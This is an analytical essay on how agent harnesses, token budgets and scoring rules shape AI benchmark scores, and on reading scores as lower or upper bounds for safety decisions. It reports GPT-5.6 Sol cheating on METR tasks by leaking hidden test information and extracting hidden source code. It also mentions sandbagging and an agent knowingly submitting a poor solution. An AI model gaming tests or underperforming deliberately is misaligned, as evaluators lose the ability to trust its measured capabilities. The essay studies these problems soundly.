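| Context | Size limit, summaries, retrieval, lasting memory | 32,000 tokens; summaries of old steps; the five most relevant old steps retrieved |
| Scheduling | Main loop, stopping rule, retries, use of other agents | Up to three tries after a failure; can go back three checkpoints |
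| Observability | Logs and other records | Full logs; last ten checkpoints kept |
| Verification | Checks on the agent's work during the run | Self-check at every step; validation of all output; detection of repeated actions |
| Governance | Permissions, handling of secrets, human approval | A list of permitted tools |

These settings are worth disclosing because changing them can change the score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite the software company Vercel, whose agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% when its developers cut its tools from 15 to two. Context settings can also change without a change in the harness's name. With Astra, OpenAI introduced a way for Codex to keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session. The feature was optional at first, and OpenAI planned to make it the default, so a score reported as "in Codex" may have been obtained with or without it.

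Governance can matter even more for safety scores. In an internal OpenAI test of computer use, GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in 22.0% of cases and Astra in 2.4%. With Auto-review, a safeguard that can refuse an agent's actions, the rates fell to 4.3% and 1.8%, which shrank Astra's advantage from 19.6 percentage points to 2.5. OpenAI used a generic harness without its usual protections to compare Astra with other companies' models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Opus 5.5's safety as an agent was likewise tested without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production. Both tests measure the models more than the protected products that customers use.

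Zhang, Xu and colleagues ask for network access to be disclosed, but they don't state whether *H*₃ had any in either their example or their fuller specification. This omission matters on SWE-bench because the projects' real fixes are available online.

The seven layers also cover only the harness, so a reader needs a few more lines about the model, the test and the result:

| Additional line | GPT-5.4 in *H*₃ |
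|---|---|
| Model and settings | OpenAI's API with default settings; at most 4,096 tokens per output |
| Test and scorer | 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified; the standard SWE-bench scorer |
| Result of each run | 64% and 63% |
| Tokens, cost and time | 10.0 million tokens; $23.05; 2.4 hours if run one after another |
| Share of attempts that gave an answer | Not reported |
| Other harnesses tried | 55.0% in *H*₁ and 58.5% in *H*₂ |

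The first line should state the reasoning effort and name any second model that takes over after a refusal. Listing the effort as "default" isn't quite enough, because a provider can change its defaults. Vats and Golev make this point about their own study, which used whatever settings the provider applied at the time.

A system card should report tokens, cost and time because they don't always rise and fall together. In the experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 used 60.4 million tokens in *H*₁ and 47.7 million in *H*₃, yet its cost rose from $24.29 to $33.83. GPT-5.4 used roughly half as many tokens in *H*₃ as in *H*₁ and cost about a third less. The card should also state how the developer counted tokens, since harnesses count them differently.

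Reporting the share of attempts that gave an answer is useful, but a breakdown of how runs ended is more useful. In Vats and Golev's test with MiniMax M2.5, 10 of OpenCode's 50 runs failed because they ran out of time. OpenHands-SDK had six such failures and six more from reaching its turn limit, which OpenCode didn't have. A customer might fix these failures by raising the limits, but another eight OpenHands-SDK runs ended with plausible but incorrect solutions.

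Finally, printing each run's result lets readers see how much the score varies between runs. Even with only two runs, readers learn more from 64% and 63% than from the average of 63.5%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also suggest measures taken from the logs, such as how often an agent gets back to useful work within a few steps of an error. They didn't calculate these measures for their own grid, and disclosing them seems less urgent than disclosing the basic facts about limits and attempts.

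### Objections to fuller disclosure

Developers compete partly on their harnesses, so they may not want to describe them, but a system card needs only the harness's settings, not its code. A company can disclose that its harness has a limit of 50 steps or summarises old messages without revealing the summarisation prompt. If the harness is already on sale, the company can give the exact version number so that outsiders can run the same version, even if they can't inspect it.

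The objection is stronger for a harness that exists only inside the company. An outside evaluator could inspect it and confirm what the card says without publishing the details. Several AI companies have recently promised to admit such evaluators, but there is little agreement about who is qualified. Cadena 3's *Evaluadores de IA embebidos* reports criticism of Anthropic's decision to appoint the consultancy Accenture as its first outside evaluator. It also quotes Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, who regards reproducibility as an important part of trusting a result. If nobody outside the company can rerun or inspect the system, the company can still publish the score, but readers should treat it as the company's own claim.

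Disclosing every setting could make a system card too long. The full specification from Zhang, Xu and colleagues has 25 rows for a single benchmark, and a card may report dozens of benchmarks. Most readers need only a short line beside each score with the harness, effort, limits and number of attempts. The rest can go in a separate file, and one file can cover every benchmark that used the same setup.

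Such a file, generated from the settings of the actual run, might also prevent errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 first said that one test had a limit of 1 million tokens. Six days later, Anthropic corrected this to an unlimited token budget. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected "OSWorld" to "OSWorld-Verified", a different version of the test. These mistakes are easy to make in a long document, and Anthropic deserves credit for listing the corrections. When some safety tests changed, OpenAI added results for the new versions to an appendix of the Astra card, with a dated note.

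The hardest objection to answer, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues concede, is that a developer can still choose the harness that gives its model the best score. An honest card could report the best of ten harnesses and leave out the other nine, so the specimen lists the other harnesses tried. A developer could omit its failed attempts from that list, so a second score in a public harness offers better protection, because others can check it.

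Rerunning a benchmark with a second harness can be expensive. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, reports that testing some agents on ExploitBench cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Expecting a second run of every benchmark at that price would be unreasonable, but rerunning only the two or three benchmarks in a launch announcement's headline seems a modest expense for a company releasing a frontier model.

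If two cards report different models and different harnesses, comparing them shows what changed but not how many points each change was worth. Measuring that requires running the missing combinations of model and harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the card's usefulness when they suggest that comparing two cards can show whether a gap comes from the model, the harness or their interaction.

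### How to compare two published scores

A reader with two scores and incomplete information can work through these steps:

1. Decide what the comparison is for. Scores from native harnesses will do for buying a finished product, but not for choosing a model to put in another harness.
2. Check that both agents took the same test, including the version, the tasks and the scoring rule. Names can hide a change. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5, it cited a result on Frontier-Bench, the earlier name of Terminal-Bench 3.0. That result doesn't belong beside a score from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has a different set of tasks.
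3. Find out who ran each test. If a developer copied a rival's score, go back to the original, which may name a harness that the copy leaves out.
4. Compare the harness, effort, tools, limits and any fallback model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite scores for Grok 4 on SWE-bench Verified of 58.6% in SWE-agent and 72–75% in the harness of its developer, xAI. Comparing xAI's figure with a rival's score in SWE-agent could give Grok credit for 14 to 16 points that came with the harness.
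5. Compare the gap with the likely error, using the numbers of attempts and tasks. If neither is available, treat a gap of a few points as a tie.

A reader should not compare scores if the tests differ in tasks or scoring and nobody has rescored the runs the same way. Opus 4.8's 20.6% and Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 can't be compared for this reason, however large the gap.

If the test is the same but a harness is unknown, readers can still compare the reported scores, but they shouldn't rank the models unless the gap is much larger than a change of harness usually produces on that benchmark. By this standard, Anthropic reported the better result on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (66.4% for Opus 5.5, against 57.9% for Astra), but readers can't tell from these scores which model would do better in a third company's harness. That company would learn more by running both models in its own harness on a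 sample of its own tasks.

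## Reading a score as a lower bound, an upper bound or neither

Anthropic's 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is useful even to a company that will never run the model in the same harness. If the score is sound, at least one harness gets that much out of the model, and a better one might get more. The score is therefore a lower bound on reachable performance, meaning the highest pass rate that anyone could get from the model on tasks of this kind with a stated budget. If *B*_max(*M*) is the reachable performance of model *M*, then

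*B*_max(*M*) ≥ *B*(*M*, *H*) for every harness *H*.

A model's score in one harness is, by the definition of a maximum, a lower bound on its best score across all harnesses. A poor harness makes this bound loose but can't make it wrong. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 98.6% in another, so the first score was a correct but loose lower bound.

The definition has to restrict *H* to harnesses that would work about as well on new tasks of the same kind. Otherwise, *H* could be a harness that replays stored solutions, like the one ARC Prize released for its public games. Reachable performance would then be 100% for every model, and the bound would be useless.

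The inequality is also about true pass rates, and a published score is only a measurement of one. Errors that lower the score leave the bound intact, but errors that raise it can break it:

| What went wrong | Effect on the score | Is it still a lower bound? |
|---|---|---|
| A tool failed, or the time limit was too short | Too low | Yes, but a loose one |
| The scorer rejected correct work | Too low | Yes, but a loose one |
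| The model refused some of the tasks | Too low | Yes, but a loose one |
| The model had seen the answers or found them online | Too high | No |
| The model exploited a flaw in the test | Too high | No |
| The harness contained the solution | Too high | No |
| The run was lucky | Too high | Only after subtracting a margin for error |

Opus 4.5's 78% on CORE-Bench was a valid lower bound on the model's ability even before HAL corrected the grading and raised the score to 95%. OB-1's Terminal-Bench score was invalid as a lower bound because its developer had stored encrypted solutions in the harness. If a harness contains prewritten recipes, the score is a lower bound only for the model and the recipes together.

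With a single harness, a score of 66% on 100 tasks has a standard error of 4.7 points. Subtracting 1.6 standard errors from the score lets the evaluator claim with 95% confidence that the true pass rate with that harness is at least 58%.

### The best of five harnesses

The margin has to be larger if the evaluator tried several harnesses and reported the best result. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 60% in each of five harnesses, and the evaluator tests each one on 100 tasks. The standard error of each score is

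√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 points.

Some harnesses will score above 60% by luck and others below it, and the evaluator picks the luckiest. The highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean. The best of the five scores therefore averages

60 + 1.163 × 4.9 ≈ 65.7%.

With ten harnesses, the best score would average about 67.5%. All the harnesses in this example are equally good, so the extra points come entirely from choosing the best score after seeing the results. If 66% is the best of five independent scores, the evaluator should subtract about 2.3 standard errors instead of 1.6, which moves the lower bound from 58% to 55%.

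The effect is smaller when all five harnesses attempt the same tasks, as they normally would, because an easy set of tasks then raises all five scores together. As with two models on the same tasks, the gap between two harnesses has a standard error of about √*d* points if they get different results on *d* of the 100 tasks. Each harness therefore contributes √(*d*/2) points of separate luck. The best of five then averages about

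60 + 1.163 × √(*d*/2).

Independent results would differ on about 48 tasks, which gives 65.7% again. If the results differ on only 20 tasks, the average falls to 63.7%, and if they differ on five, it falls to 61.8%. The bias is also smaller if one harness is clearly better than the others, because luck then has less influence on the choice of harness.

Rerunning the winning harness on the same tasks removes only the bias from luck in the first run. The harness may also have won because it happens to suit those 100 tasks. If the evaluator scores it on fresh tasks instead, neither kind of luck can raise the new score, which will average 60%.

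METR is a research nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff choose a harness and fix spurious failures on a small development set, then run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate test set. Because the development set is small, they may pick the second-best harness, which would make the final score a looser lower bound but wouldn't inflate it.

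### Why a user may get less

Even a valid lower bound on reachable performance can be higher than the pass rate a particular user gets. The developer may have tuned the harness to tasks like those in the benchmark, and some of the gain may disappear on other work. The test may also have allowed more compute than the user will pay for.

*More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, shows how much the token budget matters. It reports time horizons for cybersecurity tasks, meaning the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability. At 80% reliability, the most capable models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Both figures can be accurate, but a customer who stops the agent at 2.5 million tokens should expect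 the shorter horizon.

Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. A user benefits from this only if they can tell which attempt worked. Running a program's tests might be enough to verify a bug fix, but there may be no such check for a market report.

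*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes tests in which a model could submit up to 999 answers per run and revise its work between submissions. A second model stopped the run if three or more answers in a row were essentially the same. This is a sensible way to look for the limit of a model's ability, but someone who has to act on the first answer should expect a lower pass rate.

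Benchmark tasks are also tidier than most work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when graders judged the work as a whole. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, since someone who already knew the project would probably need less time.

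### What would make a score an upper bound

A score is an upper bound on reachable performance only if further elicitation wouldn't raise it. Nobody can try every harness, so evaluators look for signs that extra effort has stopped helping. The simplest check is to raise the budget and see whether the score rises. AISI calls a score a lower bound if it is still rising with the budget when the test ends.

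The curve is often still rising. About 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. But on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

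A tight token budget affects long tasks first, so failures on the longest tasks are the weakest evidence that a model lacks the ability. AISI compared the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task with the time the task takes a skilled person, and found that the tokens needed rise roughly as the human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. The relationship varies a lot from task to task, and AISI has tested it only in cybersecurity and software engineering.

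A flat curve is limited evidence. If doubling the budget makes an agent pass five more tasks out of 100 but fail five it used to pass, the score stays the same. The standard error of the change is 3.2 points, though, so a real gain of 5 points would be hard to rule out. The curve also applies only to the harness tested, and a different harness may still raise the score a great deal, as it did for Astra.

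### METR's harnesses against Claude Code and Codex

A second check is to try a very different harness, which METR has done several times. It normally uses one of two general-purpose harnesses. ReAct is a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several propose actions and others rate the proposals. The harness then carries out only the highest-rated action. Critics suspected that these harnesses lowered models' scores, because Anthropic and OpenAI had put so much work into their own.

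In February, METR (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct with the same model in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe with GPT-5 in Codex. It bootstrapped the results, redrawing them at random many times to see how often each harness came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, practically a tie, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. The second result favours Triframe, METR's harness, but neither difference was statistically significant.

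METR also looked for faults that might have held the native harnesses back. It read transcripts of tasks where those harnesses had done much worse, and found that the scorer had rejected some correct answers for containing extra spaces or line breaks. METR rescored those runs. Since Claude Code's results hadn't clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, METR repeated the test with 32 million, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

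The transcripts suggest why products designed for interactive use had no advantage. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes completed its plan, found that the solution was poor and submitted it anyway.

METR's adaptations of both products were still rough, and it thinks prompts telling the agent not to give up early might have helped moderately. It also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI's version specialised for coding, which might have worked better in Codex. Some users still believe that GPT models do better in Codex than elsewhere. One comment on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post criticising METR's measurements, describes this as the general consensus, and a reply points to METR's tests.

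These tests are good evidence that METR's harnesses weren't far behind the native ones on METR's own tasks, but this doesn't extend to standard harnesses in general. The same model, Opus 4.5, scored 36 points higher on CORE-Bench with Claude Code than with HAL's harness. One likely reason for the difference is that METR checks its choice of harness for each model before the main test, whereas HAL used the same specialised harness for every model.

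### Which bound a safety decision needs

The distinction matters most when a score informs a decision about dangerous capabilities. An evaluator needs only a lower bound to claim that a model can do something dangerous. If an agent has repeatedly broken into a simulated network without help, for example, the evaluator doesn't need to test the model in other harnesses. But claiming that a model can't do something requires an upper bound, which a low score in a standard harness doesn't provide.

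AISI's results show how easily a tester could underestimate a model by setting too small a token budget. Its test "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have seen every model fail.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a similar example. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks in a set of narrower tests. When AISI removed the limit, the model also succeeded on every attempt at the sixth.

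A negative result can also become outdated when the developer updates the model. No model had completed AISI's other network attack, "Cooling Tower", until a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, aims to measure everything a determined attacker could get out of a model. Testers use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses and the best harnesses available. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, testers should also try fine-tuning it, because attackers could do the same. Even so, the framework treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use.

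If a model stays below the warning levels that OpenAI set in advance for its automated tests, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability, which treats a lower bound as an upper bound. The inference can still be reasonable if the warning level is so far below the dangerous level that better elicitation is unlikely to close the gap. OpenAI says it allows for the uncertainty, but its section on measurement doesn't say how large the allowance should be. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly objects that "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities".

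The EU addresses elicitation more directly in the safety chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which applies to the most capable models. Appendix 3.2 requires developers who sign the code to use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", and defines state of the art as going beyond best practice. They must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The methods listed include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adapting the harness, tools and computing budget.

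The appendix also sets two minimum standards for the developer's elicitation. It has to match what the relevant attackers could manage and how people are likely to use the model, including an equivalent harness and tools. A score from a deliberately minimal harness would probably fail the second standard if the developer sells the model in a much fuller one. It might also fail the first, because attackers can build harnesses too.

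Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams also need enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and engineers who can find bugs or refusals that lower the scores. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

These rules should make under-elicitation less likely, but the appendix doesn't say what evidence would show that elicitation was sufficient. Signing the code is also voluntary, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission was due to start enforcing against them in August 2026.

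Published accounts of elicitation can be brief. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers report with the code's requirements. One entry mentions flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and results from five attempts per question in tests related to weapons of mass destruction. Neither detail shows whether a sixth attempt or a better harness would have changed the result.

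### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

The scoring rule can matter as much as the harness. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in ReAct and detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested in that harness. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

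METR calculated Sol's time horizon at 50% reliability in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. If Sol had worked honestly on the tasks where it cheated, it would probably have solved some and failed others. Counting all those attempts as failures therefore probably understates what it could do in this harness, and counting them all as successes probably overstates it. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

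The highest figure is also far outside the range of the test. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day. If Sol gets credit for nearly all of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to show where its success rate falls to 50%, and the estimate depends on extending a curve well beyond the data. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

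The first row is the one to use for a claim about what Sol can do, and the cautious figure is 5 hours, the bottom of its interval. Even that figure assumes that METR caught most of the cheating. None of the rows supports a claim about what Sol can't do. The last row is the closest to an upper limit, but it applies only to ReAct and is too high to rule out anything of interest. The scoring rule also changes Sol's ranking. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

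Whether to count a cheating attempt depends on the claim the score is meant to support. Extracting hidden source code is little evidence of whether Sol can write the program the task asked for, but it is relevant to whether Sol can find and exploit weaknesses in software. METR also believes that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Clearer instructions in the harness might therefore reduce Sol's cheating and make the measurement more useful.

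METR still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that Sol wasn't far beyond the best existing models. This is a sensible way to argue for an upper limit when the main test can't provide one, but outsiders can't fully check it. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

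METR combined evidence in a similar way in its earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, judging the risk to be low from its test results, the model's reasoning traces and OpenAI's own statements about elicitation. It also extended the time-horizon trend aggressively over the next six months to allow for progress after the test.

### When "lower bound" becomes an excuse

If every score is only a lower bound, low scores seem to carry no information, because someone can always say that a better harness would have raised them. No test can disprove this, since there is always another harness to try. A developer could use the argument to dismiss any disappointing result, and a campaigner could use it to keep calling a model dangerous after it has scored low on every test.

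A claim of under-elicitation can be tested if it is specific enough. OpenAI blamed two settings for Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3, and that explanation would have been wrong if changing them hadn't raised the score. The objection does apply to a critic who says only that the harness must have been bad, because that claim doesn't identify anything to test.

Evaluators can also document how hard they tried to raise a score. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* asks researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix egregious failures and try every prompting technique that might help. It also requires them to report techniques that made no difference. Ten failed attempts to raise a score are much better evidence of a limit than a single score with no record of such attempts. AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more compute still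 lets a model solve harder tasks.

Such checks can be expensive because, as AISI notes, a reliable estimate of a model's ceiling takes many tasks and several repeats of each. It may be enough to show a limit for a particular kind of attacker. AISI's protocol distinguishes attackers by skill, knowledge and access to computing. An evaluator might show that a small group with a $10,000 budget and today's public harnesses is unlikely to get a model to complete an attack, but can't show that nobody ever will. Later tests could disprove even the narrower claim, and evaluators need to revisit it whenever computing gets cheaper or harnesses improve.

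An evaluator may have good reasons to publish a score that it knows is too low. AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token limit and simple harness partly so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that their time horizons can't be calculated. AISI states that the limit understates what the models can do, and its tests at 50 million tokens give some idea of how much. The error varies between models. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher budget, so using the same limit for every model can still understate progress.

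Developers could also estimate how much capability their tests miss. In an early report under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must add safeguards, Anthropic informally estimated the chance that three more months of elicitation work, without further pretraining, would take the model past a warning line. The estimates were about 30% for autonomous replication and 5% for cyberattacks. Anthropic (2026) has since updated the policy, most recently in May, so these figures only show past practice. But they were far more informative than the words "lower bound" would have been. A 30% chance is too high to support a claim that the model can't do something, while 5% might be low enough if the warning line is well short of real danger.
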